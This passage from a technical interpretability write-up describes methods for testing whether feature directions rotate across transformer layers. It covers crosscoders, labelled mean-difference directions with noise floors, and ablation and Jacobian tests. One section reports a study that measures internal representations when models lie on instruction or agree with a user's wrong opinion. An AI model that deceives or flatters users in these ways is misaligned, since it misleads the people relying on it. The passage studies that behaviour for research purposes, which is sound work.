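where each component $r$ has one vector $w_r$ and one profile of strengths $v_{lr}$ across the layers. All latents share these components, and a latent chooses only the weights $u_{ir}$. A latent that uses one component keeps the same axis at every layer. To go from (1, 0) at layer 8 to (1, 1.33) at layer 10, the French latent needs one component along (1, 0) that is equally strong at both layers, and another along (0, 1) that is absent at layer 8. If the dictionary has too few components to provide the second, the French direction will stay close to (1, 0) and the turn will become reconstruction error.

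At full size, each latent probably has enough decoder parameters. In the other factorisation, which Demou and colleagues used for their main results, each latent in the GPT-2 small version has 6,100 of its own, compared with 6,144 in a standard crosscoder (768 for each of eight layers). Cutting the total number of parameters to an eighth is riskier, because in Pythia-410M this more than doubled the reconstruction error, and some of the lost detail could be how individual features turn. Even at full size, all latents share the factors that describe the layers, so a turn common to many features may be easier to learn than one specific to French.

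Masking instead changes which features get latents. Content that exists at only one layer is hard to reconstruct when that layer is hidden, so training favours content that persists across layers. A survey of the resulting latents could overstate how many layers features usually persist for.

Masking might also add false drift. Suppose layer 10 is hidden and the new feature $y$ isn't present at any other layer in the crosscoder. The best prediction of $y$ from the French latent is $\beta z$, so training pushes that latent's layer-10 direction to include an added $\beta h$. This happens even if $y$ has its own latent, because that latent can't fire while layer 10 is hidden. With 5% of inputs hidden, the effect is probably small, but it should grow with the masking rate.

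An analyst can measure both effects by planting features in the data. The analyst rotates some of them by a known angle, leaves others fixed, and adds new features at layer 10 that are correlated with some of the fixed ones. The analyst then trains crosscoders with several ranks and masking rates. If the measured rotation of a planted feature shrinks as the rank falls, the factorisation is hiding drift. If the fixed features that are correlated with new ones seem to rotate more as masking increases, masking is creating false drift.

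### Noise and fit in a joint dictionary

Dictionaries trained on several layers at once still need a noise floor. The correction based on same-layer agreement assumes that the errors at layers 8 and 10 are independent, but in one crosscoder both directions depend on the same activations. If the French latent also fires on some legal text in other languages, both of its directions may tilt towards legal language, which would make their cosine too high.

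To make the direction estimates at two layers independent again, the analyst can train two crosscoders from different seeds on different text, pair their latents by activation, and compare the layer-8 direction from one with the layer-10 direction from the other. Comparing paired latents at the same layer gives the noise floor, which is how much the directions differ because of training alone. The analyst has to match latents again, but this is easier than before because both dictionaries describe the same set of layers.

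Differences in decoder length need a control too. *ChronoLens* (2026) uses crosscoders to compare languages and historical periods. It checks whether each feature that looks specific to one condition also explains activations in the others, and relabels the feature as shared if it does. It also trains a null crosscoder, and counts the real one as separating the conditions only if it has at least twice as many specific features as the null. For layers, a crosscoder trained on planted features that all persist would serve as a null for features that seem to appear or disappear.

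The fit can also get worse with depth. Soligo, Read and colleagues (2025), in *Replication Crosscoder-based Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, trained crosscoders on five points in the residual stream of a four-layer model that writes children's stories. The unexplained share of variance was 3.5 to 4.5 times as high at the last layer as at the first. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) measured how much of the same model's performance remained when reconstructions replaced real activations. The score fell from above 0.9 in the first layer to 0.13 in the last.

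Soligo and colleagues' version of that score stayed above 0.8 at every layer. The different baselines probably explain much of the gap. Soligo and colleagues compared the damage with the effect of zeroing the whole stream, while *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* compared it with the effect of zeroing one MLP, which usually does much less harm. Either way, the directions at the last layers come from a poorer fit, so an apparent increase in drift there could be partly error. The analyst should report reconstruction separately for each layer, because an average over layers would hide the poorer fit at the end.

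### Learning the links between layers

Sparse-to-sparse training fixes neither the direction nor the activation. Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026), in *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering*, give each layer its own encoder and a decoder that predicts the stream at the next layer. In the main phase of training, the next layer's encoder encodes both this prediction and the real stream, and the loss compares the resulting latents. Training starts at the output and works back towards the input, with each finished layer frozen.

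The links between latents come from multiplying the next layer's encoder matrix by the current layer's decoder matrix. Each entry shows how strongly one latent would drive another if thresholds and biases had no effect. In GPT-2 Large, the five strongest links accounted for 54.5% of a latent's total link strength on average, compared with 37.4% for crosscoders and 23.1% for separately trained SAEs. When Kaneko and colleagues forced all layers to share one encoder, the figure was 20.7%, so giving latents the same index at every layer doesn't by itself produce clear correspondences.

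A latent can have several successors or none, which neither a multi-layer SAE nor a crosscoder allows. Kaneko and colleagues followed the links between latents through GPT-2 Large and found that a latent for positive evaluations, such as "excellent performance", kept a clear successor from layer 14 to layer 17. A latent for speech split into one for content and one for attribution, and another for local syntax gradually lost its successor.

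Kaneko and colleagues warn that these link measures partly overlap with the method's training objective, and they rely more on interventions as evidence. On average, removing the most active latents changed the model's output more than doing the same with the strongest competing method, though not in Pythia-160M. This supports the claim that the latents matter to the output, but it doesn't establish that two linked latents represent the same feature. In a study of drift, the links work best as candidate pairs, which the analyst then checks by their activations on new text. The decoder vectors also describe the stream one layer after the one the latents read, so the analyst has to shift the layer labels by one before comparing these directions with those from an ordinary SAE.

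## Checking with labelled concepts and no dictionary

An analyst who already knows which feature to study can measure its drift without training a dictionary. They collect texts that express the concept and texts that don't, run both sets through the model, and subtract one average activation from the other. At layer $l$, the difference-in-means direction is

$$u^{(l)} = \frac{\bar h_+^{(l)} - \bar h_-^{(l)}}{\|\bar h_+^{(l)} - \bar h_-^{(l)}\|},$$

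where $\bar h_+^{(l)}$ is the average over texts with the concept and $\bar h_-^{(l)}$ the average over texts without it. This is the $\delta$ of the opening section, scaled to length 1.

The same two sets of labelled texts give a direction at every layer, without random seeds, a sparsity penalty, or latents that can split or need pairing. If the French latent turns by 53° between layers 8 and 10, comparing the labelled directions at those layers gives a largely separate measurement of the same turn. But the labelled direction depends on which texts the analyst chose, and it also reflects every other property that differs between the two sets.

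### What the labels bring in

The choice of opposite matters as much as the choice of concept. A French-minus-English direction includes the differences between Romance and Germanic languages, most of which a French-minus-Spanish direction leaves out. For this reason, *From Stories to Features* (Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues, 2026) treats a concept and its opposite as a single unit, and builds directions for 1,036 such pairs from about two million synthetic stories.

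Labels can also be wrong. Human raters checked the passages that Henry used for 17 concepts and found the contrast passages valid for 14. For moral valence, many contrast passages were morally bad instead of neutral, so that direction separates two opposites rather than marking whether a concept is present. The original labels for data exfiltration were reversed in about 72% of pairs.

Correlated properties are the main danger when measuring drift, because they tilt a labelled direction just as they tilt a crosscoder's decoder vector. Suppose legal texts are more common among the French examples than the English ones. If the labelled direction has a legal component perpendicular to its French component, and the legal component grows from 0.2 times the size of the French one at layer 8 to the same size at layer 10, the labelled direction turns by 34° even though neither feature's direction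 has changed.

*Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026) found that roughly a third of the apparent similarity between two emotion directions in a speech model came from the speakers' voices. That share disappeared when the two directions came from different speakers.

Matched examples reduce the problem. For each story pair, Scherbakov and colleagues' generator wrote one shared setup and then two stories from it, both in the same language and genre. An analyst with less control over the texts can compute the turn once using legal French and legal English, and again using non-legal French and non-legal English, then check that the two angles agree.

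The choice of tokens also matters. Gangloff compared the last token of each text with the average over all tokens, scoring each by AUROC. Averages of the input embeddings, before any layer has acted, reached 0.90 to 0.91 because texts about different concepts use different words. The last token's embedding was at chance. An early direction may therefore mostly reflect vocabulary if it comes from averaged tokens, or be mostly noise if it comes from the last token. In both cases, its angle to a later layer's direction could be large even if the model's own feature never changed direction.

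### A split-half floor at both layers

A different sample of texts would give a somewhat different direction, so labelled directions need a noise floor too. The analyst splits the texts in half, computes a direction from each half at the same layer, and takes the cosine between the two directions.

Varshney (2026), in *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence*, gives a formula for this floor. Let $n$ be the number of texts in each class and $d$ the number of dimensions. Let $\rho$ be the distance between the class averages divided by the standard deviation of activations within a class, per dimension. Both halves contain the same true difference, but each adds its own sampling error to the squared length, so the expected cosine is about

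$$\frac{1}{1 + 4/\kappa}, \qquad \kappa = \frac{n\rho^2}{d}.$$

Varshney tested this on harmful and harmless prompts in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, with 256 prompts per class. The measured floors at six layers were between 0.979 and 0.994, all within 0.001 of the formula's values. They rose between layers 12 and 16, where $\rho$ nearly doubled. With only 20 prompts per class, the same formula gives floors of 0.79 at layer 8 and 0.92 at layer 16, so one layer's floor can't be used for another.

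High classification accuracy doesn't guarantee a stable direction. Scherbakov and colleagues' directions from eight stories per side separated new stories with a median AUROC of 0.81 to 0.93, but two directions from different sets of eight had a cosine similarity of only 0.39 to 0.47. The similarity was 0.91 to 0.93 with 128 stories per side, and above 0.99 for directions from two halves of the full 1,000.

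The weights of a trained classifier are usually worse than mean differences for measuring drift. On English text, *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (2026) found a split-half agreement of 0.858 for mean differences and 0.516 for classifier weights. This comparison somewhat favours mean differences, because the paper chose the layers where their split-half agreement was highest.

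If the same texts supply the directions at both layers, the two errors aren't independent, so the noise correction isn't valid, just as it isn't for a single crosscoder. For example, an unusual French text shifts the estimated direction at layer 8, and the residual stream carries much of that error forward to layer 10. In Gangloff's results, the split-half reliability of a concept vector was about 0.70 in the middle layers, which corresponds to about 0.82 for two full-sized sets of texts. Cosines between adjacent layers were 0.88 to 0.90. Dividing 0.89 by 0.82 gives 1.08, but a cosine can't exceed 1.

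The solution is to take the two layers' directions from different halves. Call the halves A and B:

1. Compute directions from A and from B at both layers.
2. Take the cosine between A and B at layer 8, and again at layer 10. These are the two floors.
3. Compare A at layer 8 with B at layer 10, then B at layer 8 with A at layer 10, and average the two cosines.
4. Divide that average by the square root of the product of the floors.

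Suppose the floors are 0.90 and 0.80 and the average in step 3 is 0.51. The corrected cosine is 0.51/0.85 = 0.60, or 53°. If the analyst had used the same half at both layers, and its error had carried over with a cosine of 0.8, the measured cosine would have been 0.62, and dividing by 0.85 would have given an angle of 43°.

Texts that resemble one another because of a shared trait should go in the same half. *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) splits by patient, and *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* splits by speaker. For French, splitting by document or topic would be sensible. Repeating the split many times also shows how much the floor varies.

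Varshney uses that variation to decide whether a direction has moved after quantisation, which stores a model's weights at lower precision. At 4 bits, the refusal direction had a cosine of 0.965 with the original. The floor within the 4-bit model was 0.980, with a standard deviation of 0.005 across splits, so the gap was too large to be sampling noise. At 8 bits, the cosine was 0.9999. Varshney recommends reporting such a result as "no detected movement", because a small rotation could go unnoticed.

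### How far labelled directions turn in 29 models

Henry's survey, cited earlier for its mean cosine of 0.285, covers 29 base models with 70 million to 14 billion parameters. It measures 17 concepts, including negation, sarcasm and urgency, in each model, for a total of 493 concept-model pairs. Nearly every concept has 250 matched pairs of passages, and Henry reads the activation at the last token.

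The cosine of 0.285 compares the two ends of a region in which a concept forms, so it depends on how Henry draws the regions. At each layer, a separation score divides the distance between the class averages by the spread within the classes:

$$S(l) = \frac{\|\bar h_+^{(l)} - \bar h_-^{(l)}\|}{\sqrt{\tfrac12\left(\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma_+^{(l)} + \mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma_-^{(l)}\right)}}.$$

$\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma$ is the total variance within a class. The score rises and falls with depth, and a region runs from one low point of the curve to the next. The regions cover the whole network, and each concept-model pair has 2.21 of them on average. In 91.5% of the 493 pairs, the cosine between a region's first and last layers, averaged over the pair's regions, was below 0.5.

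To check whether this was noise, Henry measured split-half floors in eight models. Seven had floors of 0.966 to 0.975, with a mean of 0.970. But Henry measured them at the layer where separation peaks, and acknowledges that the direction at a region's first layer is noisier. If errors at the two ends were independent, the floor at the first layer would have to be about 0.08 for noise alone to produce a cosine of 0.285. A floor that low seems unlikely for most regions. However, every pair has one region that starts at the model's first layer, where the last token has had little chance to gather information from the text, and those regions could be lowering the average.

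The cosine also depends on how finely the method divides the network. A direction can turn further across a wider region, and the correlation between a region's width and its cosine was −0.53. Weighting every region equally, instead of every concept-model pair, raises the mean cosine from 0.285 to 0.342. The largest turn in a single layer is much less correlated with region width (−0.07). Henry measures this turn as one minus the absolute cosine. It averaged 0.380, which corresponds to an absolute cosine of 0.62 between neighbouring layers.

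Henry takes absolute values, so a turn of 127° counts as 53°. A study of drift should keep the sign. Henry drops it because it depends only on which class the analyst calls positive, but that choice is the same at every layer, so the sign is meaningful when comparing layers.

Even with a suitable floor at both ends, 0.285 wouldn't show that each concept moves in its own way. At Oskin's 29° per layer, turns in unrelated planes would lower the cosine to 0.30 after nine layers, and Henry's regions average roughly a dozen layers. Gangloff tested for shared movement by fitting one linear map on three quarters of the concepts and applying it to the rest. For layers four apart, this raised the cosines from 0.58–0.79 to 0.79–0.91. Some of that gain may come from sampling noise that the layers share, but a similar test on Henry's data would show how much of the turn is specific to each concept.

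The eighth model, gemma-2-2b, had a floor of only 0.760. The concepts were still present, since a classifier trained on half of the pairs reached an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.999 on the other half. But the difference between matched passages varied along many more axes than in other models, so 250 pairs weren't enough to estimate its average direction well. Henry fitted the agreement between estimates from $n$ pairs as $1/(1 + c/n)$, with a median $c$ of about 49 for gemma-2-2b and 3.3 for GPT-2. On that curve, a floor of 0.95 requires about 930 pairs in gemma-2-2b and 63 in GPT-2. Henry recommends checking the floor before using the method on a new model and adding pairs if it is low.

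### Whether a direction settles

Henry proposed that a direction turns while a concept forms and then settles. In the first version of the paper, the direction at the end of a region had a mean cosine of 0.942 with the direction one layer later. Version 2, from August 2026, corrects an error in this figure. For the 493 of 1,091 regions that end at the model's last layer, the calculation compared that layer with itself and returned exactly 1. Without those regions the mean is 0.828. This is lower than Gangloff's cosines between adjacent layers in other models, so it is weak evidence of settling. Version 2 also withdraws the claim that the direction stays stable through the remaining layers, because Henry had not measured this.

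Henry also tested whether the layer just after a region, where the concept has supposedly settled, is a better place to intervene than the peak. In 341 of 493 pairs (69.2%), removing the concept's direction at that layer left less separation at the final layer than removing it at the peak. But that layer is usually deeper than the peak, so the model has fewer layers left in which to rebuild the concept.

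A depth-matched control compares the settled layer with another layer at a similar depth. In Henry's first attempt, the settled layers outperformed their controls in 361 of 382 pairs, by an average of 41.9 percentage points. This apparent advantage came from differences in depth and in the number of layers. Henry had removed directions at an average of 2.57 settled layers but at only one control layer, which was also shallower than most of them. When each settled layer had its own control at a similar depth, the settled layers outperformed their controls in 263 of 493 pairs (53.3%), which is indistinguishable from chance ($p = 0.456$).

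The match was still imperfect because, in 453 pairs, at least one control layer had to come from inside a region when no layers were left after it. Even so, the result gives no reason to treat the end of a region as the point where a feature stops drifting.

Appendix E of version 2 lists several other claims that Henry withdrew. An apparent difference between two types of attention and a supposed effect of model size both disappeared when the survey grew from 23 to 29 models and Henry measured some models again. Henry also dropped a $p$-value of about $3 \times 10^{-17}$ because it treated all concept-model pairs as independent, while the 17 concepts in one model tend to succeed or fail together. A survey of drift has the same problem, so its significance tests should treat each model as one observation.

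The directions passed a basic check. Removing the concept's direction reduced separation at the final layer by 66.3% on average, compared with 0.07% for a random direction.

### Divergence between two prompts

A direction can also differ between two prompts at the same layer. Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Representations in Motion*, gave models true and false statements and told them either to answer honestly or to lie. At every layer, the researchers computed one true-minus-false direction from the honest runs and another from the lying runs.

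In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the two directions were nearly parallel in the early layers. They began to separate around layer 9, became perpendicular, and ended up nearly opposite. A similar separation appeared when the task was to identify whether an object was on the left or right from another person's point of view.

This is divergence between conditions, not drift. If both directions turn by 53° together, the cosine between them stays at 1 although both have drifted. If it falls to −1, one direction may have reversed while the other stayed still, or both may have turned by 90° in opposite ways. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* compares its steering directions within a layer because this cancels any rotation they share. To measure drift in Yang and colleagues' experiment, one would compare the honest direction at layer 8 with the honest direction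 at layer 20, and do the same for the lying direction.

It's also possible that neither feature turned. Suppose the activations contain a truth feature with difference $g$ between true and false statements, and a feature for the answer the model is about to give, with difference $a$ between "True" and "False". In honest runs, the answer matches the truth. In lying runs it is the opposite, because Yang and colleagues kept only the trials in which the model followed instructions. The two measured differences are then $g + a$ and $g - a$. If $g$ and $a$ are perpendicular, the cosine between them is

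$$\frac{\|g\|^2 - \|a\|^2}{\|g\|^2 + \|a\|^2}.$$

Before the answer forms, $a$ is zero and the cosine is 1. The cosine falls to 0 when $a$ is as long as $g$, and to −0.8 when $a$ is three times as long. The growth of an answer feature could therefore produce the whole pattern. Half the sum of the unscaled differences is $g$ and half their difference is $a$, so an analyst can separate the two and measure the drift of each.

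Yang and colleagues measured the divergence as the largest drop in cosine from any layer in the first half of the network to any layer in the second half. They tested this drop by shuffling the true and false labels (or left and right) within each prompt 10,000 times and recomputing it.

| Task | Mean drop | $p$ |
|---|---|---|
| Lying | 1.447 | below 0.0001 |
| Another person's viewpoint | 1.402 | below 0.0001 |
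| Agreeing with a user's wrong opinion | 1.162 | 0.632 |
| Hallucination | 0.881 | 0.0003 |

The results for lying and viewpoint are clearly beyond chance. Yang and colleagues also describe a rotation when the model agrees with a wrong opinion, but the drop in that case was no larger than shuffled labels typically produce. Hallucination was meant to be the negative control, and it passed the test.

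The way the test works may explain both surprises. Two shuffled directions that come from the same statements share sampling noise, so they can start out parallel. If they later become unrelated, that alone lowers their cosine by about 1. The hallucination test compares questions the model reliably gets right with questions it reliably gets wrong, so its shuffled directions share less noise and probably produce smaller drops. The model's wrong answers are also the reverse of the truth, as in lying. Yang and colleagues add that hallucinated answers don't form a clear linear direction, which makes the cosine hard to interpret.

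They then looked for the cause by patching attention heads, the separate units within an attention block. They replaced a head's activations in an honest run with its average activations from lying runs. Patching a few heads in the middle layers shifted the answer towards a lie, and patching more of the top-ranked heads increased both this shift and the divergence. Patching random heads had almost no effect on either. Yang and colleagues conclude that the lying and the rotation have a common cause, not that the rotation causes the lying.

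### Comparing the labelled direction with a latent

The labelled direction is most useful alongside the dictionary result. Suppose the analyst has measured both across layers 8 and 10, with floors for each.

| Labelled French direction | French latent | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Turns by 50° | Turns by 53° | The activations associated with French have changed direction |
| Turns by 5° | Turns by 53° | A dictionary artifact, a wrong match, or a latent narrower than the label |
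| Turns by 53° | Turns by 5° | A correlated property has changed strength, or the label covers several features |

Agreement between the two methods makes splitting, absorption and bad matching less likely as explanations, but it doesn't show that the original feature moved. If a new feature at layer 10 always accompanies French, the directions found by both methods will include it. Any rotation shared by the whole residual stream will also turn both directions.

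It also helps to report the cosine between the labelled direction and the latent at each layer. If it falls from 0.9 at layer 8 to 0.5 at layer 10, the two directions no longer match closely, and the analyst should check layer 10 for a split latent or a new correlated property. Henry reports that the best-matching latents in gemma-2-2b had cosines of 0.51 to 0.84 with the labelled directions, depending on the concept. Noise in the labelled direction limits these values. With a split-half floor of 0.760, a direction computed from all 250 pairs has an expected cosine of about 0.93 with the true direction, so even a perfect latent would have a cosine no higher than that on average. The lower reported values are well below 0.93, which could mean that a concept is spread over several latents.

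When the two measures disagree, the analyst can use the latent to supply the labels. They record the tokens on which the layer-8 French latent fires, then compute the difference in means between those tokens and the rest at each layer. This keeps the latent's definition of French without relying on either dictionary's decoder. If the direction now turns by only 5°, the 53° turn probably came from the decoders or the matching. If it still turns by about 50°, the original labels probably covered a broader concept than the latent does.

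## Testing whether the later feature is carried over or computed again

Suppose the French latent and the labelled French direction both still turn by about 53° between layers 8 and 10 after all the controls so far. The French signal points in a new direction at layer 10, but this doesn't show whether the model made it from the signal at layer 8. To find out, the analyst has to change the activations at layer 8 and measure the effect at layer 10.

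### Four histories behind one cosine

On French tokens, the French component is (1, 0) after layer 8 and points along (0.6, 0.8) after layer 10. This change could happen in at least four ways.

The MLP of layer 9 could produce the later direction in several ways. It may add (0, 1.33) by relaying the signal at (1, 0) or by computing French again from accents and function words, as the opening section described. It may also add (0, 1.33) for a companion feature, such as an accented word coming next, while the skip connection carries (1, 0) forward unchanged. Or it may replace the signal, with some neurons reading (1, 0) and writing (−1, 0) to erase it while others read it and write (0.6, 0.8).

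The later signal continues the earlier one only in a relay or a replacement, so only these two cases are drift. A crosscoder spanning the MLP can't distinguish them from the others. A companion is a serious possibility near the output, where Oskin found that the answer arrives as an added component.

Erasure does happen in real models. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (Janiak, Rager and colleagues, 2023) traces the output of one first-layer attention head through a four-layer model. It uses the projection ratio, $a \cdot b / \|b\|^2$, which measures how much of an earlier output $b$ is still present in a later stream $a$. The ratio stayed near 1 until the third layer, where six of the eight attention heads wrote in the opposite direction and together removed about 90.7% of the first head's output. When Janiak and colleagues left that output out of the content that these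 six heads copy, the ratio after the third attention block was 0.91, compared with 0.12 in a normal run, so the heads erased the output because they read it.

### Splitting the later latent's input

The cheapest test needs no intervention. Let $e$ be the encoder direction of the layer-10 French latent, and let $a_l$ and $m_l$ be the outputs of the attention and MLP blocks at layer $l$. Since the stream is a sum,

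$$e \cdot x_{10} = e \cdot x_8 + e \cdot a_9 + e \cdot m_9 + e \cdot a_{10} + e \cdot m_{10}.$$

The first term is the skip connection's contribution. The analyst computes each term on French tokens and subtracts its average on other text, since a contribution that is the same on all text doesn't help distinguish French.

If $e$ is (0.6, 0.8), the skip connection contributes 0.60 and the MLP of layer 9 contributes 1.07 in three of the histories. In a replacement, the shares are 0.60 and 0.40, which makes it look as if the skip connection carried most of the feature. Splitting the MLP's share by neuron shows that the erasing neurons contribute −0.60, which cancels the skip connection's share, and the writing neurons contribute 1.00. Janiak and colleagues found that such cancellation misleads a standard attribution method. On four prompts, the first-layer head they studied seemed to favour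 the correct next word, but it seemed to do so just as much when they gave it unrelated text.

The split applies to the latent's input, before any threshold. If the latent activates only above 1.2, neither 0.60 nor 1.07 would activate it alone. Removing either share would switch the latent off, so each would seem to account for the whole activation.

If attention contributes a large share of the later feature, it may have copied the French signal from an earlier token. In that case, the model carried the feature over from a different position rather than computing it again.

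### Removing the earlier signal

Next, the analyst removes the French component after layer 8 and runs the rest of the model. If layer 9 relayed or replaced the signal, the latent's input at layer 10 falls to 0. If layer 9 added a companion or computed French again, only the skip connection's 0.60 disappears and 1.07 remains. The analyst has to remove the component at every token position, since attention could otherwise copy it back from an earlier token.

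The analyst then repeats the removal while holding the MLP's output at its original value. In a relay, the latent's input falls by 1.67 when the MLP's output can change but by only 0.60 when the analyst holds it fixed, so 1.07 of the drop passed through the MLP. If there are several blocks between the two layers, the analyst can hold all of them fixed and release one at a time to find the one that relays the signal.

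Real features will often fall between these extremes. If 0.50 of the input remains after a free removal, about 53% of the MLP's share depended on the old signal, since (1.07 − 0.50)/1.07 = 0.53.

Removing the old signal can't distinguish a companion from a recomputed feature, because neither depends on that signal. To tell them apart, the analyst needs texts in which only one of the old and new components is active. A companion that represents accents should also appear in Spanish and be absent from French sentences with no accents ahead. A recomputed French feature should follow French closely and differ from the old signal only where the evidence conflicts, as in an English sentence that quotes a French menu. These texts also test for a relay, since a relayed component should not appear where the old one is absent.

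The table gives the input to the layer-10 latent that each history predicts.

| History | From skip | From MLP | Left after removal | Left with MLP held | When the components come apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carried, with a companion | 0.60 | 1.07 | 1.07 | 1.07 | New one follows another property |
| Relayed | 0.60 | 1.07 | 0 | 1.07 | New one never appears without the old |
| Erased and replaced | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | New one never appears without the old |
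| Computed again | 0.60 | 1.07 | 1.07 | 1.07 | New one follows French even without the old |

### Predicting where the direction should go

A derivative can predict where the layer-8 direction should end up if the model carries it over. Write one layer as $h_{l+1} = h_l + F(h_l)$, where $F$ is everything that its attention and MLP blocks add. Adding a small amount $\epsilon$ of a direction $d$ at layer $l$ changes the stream at the next layer by

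$$\epsilon d + F(h_l + \epsilon d) - F(h_l) \;\approx\; \epsilon\,(I + F'(h_l))\,d \;=\; \epsilon\, J d.$$

Here $F'$ is the matrix of derivatives of the blocks' output, $I$ is the identity matrix, which comes from the skip connection, and $J = I + F'$. The transported direction is $Jd$, or $J_{10}J_9\,d$ over two layers. To approximate it without computing the full matrices, the analyst can add $\epsilon d$ at layer 8 for a small number $\epsilon$, run the model to layer 10, subtract the original layer 10 activations and divide by $\epsilon$.

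The analyst then compares the measured layer-10 direction $v$ with both $d$ and $Jd$. The cosine between $v$ and $d$ is 0.60 in all four histories. In a relay, $F'd$ is (0, 1.33), so $Jd$ is (1, 1.33) and its cosine with $v$ is 1. In a replacement, $Jd$ is (0.6, 0.8), and its cosine with $v$ is also 1. In the other two histories, the MLP adds a companion or computes French again without responding to $d$, so $Jd = d$ and the cosine between $Jd$ and $v$ is 0.60.

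A map fitted by regression can't replace $J$, because it can predict a French signal even when the model recomputes that signal. This is true of the affine maps of Poduval and colleagues and of the linear maps that Szablewski and Masiak fitted between layers. Szablewski and Masiak scored each later latent by how well the map predicted the stream's projection onto the latent's decoder direction. The map predicted many latents with an R² above 0.95 between nearby layers, and fewer as the gap widened. They acknowledge that their maps don't distinguish a transported feature from a new linear combination of earlier ones. Oskin found a cosine of 0.44 between a layer's best linear predictor and its average slope, so the two can differ considerably.

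$J$ differs from one input to the next, so the analyst has to average over inputs. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* averages derivatives between each layer and the last layer over many positions and 1,000 prompts, because a single prompt's derivative mixes the model's general tendencies with its use of a concept in that context. To test for drift, the analyst should average over French tokens. If the relaying neurons respond on only 5% of all tokens, averaging over general text shrinks the added component from 1.33 to 0.07, which makes the relay hard to detect.

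The derivative describes only small changes. Suppose the MLP's response to the French component levels off once that component reaches 0.8. Then $F'd$ is 0 at full strength, and a relay looks like a recomputation. Averaging $Jd$ over strengths from 0 to 1 solves this, because the average equals the change from adding the whole component.

$Jd$ also needs a null comparison, because a layer turns unrelated directions too. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* computed exact derivatives for every layer of three models. In Llama 3.1 8B, the ratio of the norm of $F'$ to the norm of $J$ fell from 0.963 in early layers to 0.518 in late ones. If $F'$ on average neither reinforces nor opposes the direction it acts on, these ratios imply that a random direction turns by about 74° in an early layer and 31° in a late one.

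This test is less reliable over long spans, because the layers map different input directions to similar output directions. The derivative of the whole Llama network had an effective rank of 6.7, so most of its 4,096 input directions lead to nearly the same few output directions. Two unrelated features could therefore have similar transported directions. The analyst should keep the span short and check that $v$ is closer to the transported French direction than to the transported directions of other latents.

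### Why an MLP might turn a feature

A bilinear MLP, which multiplies two linear functions of its input together, offers a simple account of why a block would respond to a feature by turning it. *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* (2024) writes such a layer's output along any chosen direction as

$$x^\top Q x = \sum_i \lambda_i\,(q_i \cdot x)^2,$$

where $q_i$ and $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of a symmetric matrix $Q$. Now let $x = c + f d$, where $f$ is the strength of one feature and $c$ is everything else in the stream. Each square expands to

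$$(q_i \cdot c)^2 + 2f\,(q_i \cdot c)(q_i \cdot d) + f^2 (q_i \cdot d)^2.$$

The middle term is proportional to $f$, so for a given background $c$, the MLP adds a vector $w$ for each unit of the feature. This changes the feature's direction from $d$ to $d + w$. Some interpretability researchers suggest that ordinary MLPs behave enough like bilinear ones for this term to explain the rotating features that Lindsey and colleagues saw in their crosscoder.

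The suggestion is plausible but needs testing, which the last term makes possible. Suppose a French component of strength $f$ leaves the layer as $(f,\; f + 0.33f^2)$. Its angle to the old axis is close to 45° when the feature is weak, 53° at a strength of 1 and 59° at a strength of 2. The vector $w$ also depends on $c$, so the angle should change with the context. Finding the same angle at every strength and in every context would be evidence against a large bilinear effect. The bilinear account describes a relay, as defined above, because $w$ disappears when the feature does.

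### Combinations of an earlier latent and an MLP latent

Droste and colleagues searched for dependence between layers on a much larger scale. They trained TopK SAEs at three places in Pythia-160M: the stream after layer 7, the output of the layer-8 MLP, and the stream after layer 8. They looked for triples $s + u \to t$, in which a latent $s$ in the earlier stream (the state) and a latent $u$ in the MLP's output (the update) jointly predict a latent $t$ in the later stream (the target).

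To find candidates, they encoded the layer-8 stream with and without the MLP's output and recorded which targets changed. They then gave each triple an interaction score,

$$\frac{E[z \mid s,u] - E[z \mid s] - E[z \mid u] + E[z]}{\mathrm{std}(z)},$$

where $z$ is the target's activation and $E[z \mid s,u]$ is its average on tokens where $s$ and $u$ are both active. From about 199 million candidates in 20 million tokens, they kept 262,735.

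For each of these, they removed the update latent's contribution from the MLP's output, encoded the altered stream and measured the target's new activation $\tilde z$. The ablation score is

$$A = \frac{E[z \mid s,u] - E[\tilde z \mid s,u]}{\mathrm{std}(z)}.$$

Droste and colleagues counted an effect as strong if $A$ was at least 2 in either direction. The figures in the opening section use this threshold. Of the 38,125 strong triples, 88.0% had both cosines below 0.7, and 62.1% had both below 0.4.

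Among triples whose update and target had a cosine of at least 0.7, 70.2% had a strong effect, compared with 14.5% of all triples tested. A high cosine is therefore good evidence that the MLP writes the target directly, though a low cosine doesn't reliably show that two latents are unconnected.

The result was weaker in Gemma-3-4B. Droste and colleagues used published SAEs and tested only the 30,000 highest-ranked triples between layers 21 and 22. They found 12,139 strong effects, and both cosines were below 0.7 in 53.6% of them. A list of the same length ranked by the cosine between update and target would have included 68.2% of the strong effects.

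These results show that decoder cosine misses many causal connections, but they don't show that one feature persists under a new direction. For example, the state latent might represent French, the update latent might represent legal language, and the target latent might represent French legal text. Removing the update would then strongly affect the target, even though the target isn't a later version of the French latent. Most of the strong triples in Pythia had a cosine near zero between state and target, which is at least as consistent with such combinations as with rotated features.

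The interaction score also penalizes a pure relay. If the update fires exactly when the state does, the three conditional averages in the formula all equal some value $M$, and the numerator becomes $E[z] - M$, which is negative whenever the target is more active than average on those tokens. In Gemma, only the top of the ranking was tested, so such a relay would probably have been left out.

In a smaller experiment on Pythia that tests the question more directly, Droste and colleagues removed the state latent and measured the update latent in the 4,096 highest-ranked pairs. The score was at least 2 in 91.9% of them, with a median of 40.6. So MLP latents often depend heavily on the earlier stream, which is necessary for a relay. To establish a relay for one feature, the analyst would also need to show that removing the state latent lowers the target, and lowers it much less when the MLP's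 output is held fixed.

Scores in standard deviations can exaggerate effects on rare latents. Suppose a target latent fires on only one token in 1,000, always with strength 1. Its standard deviation over all tokens is about 0.032, so a 6% drop on the tokens where it fires gives a score of about 2. The analyst should report the percentage drop as well.

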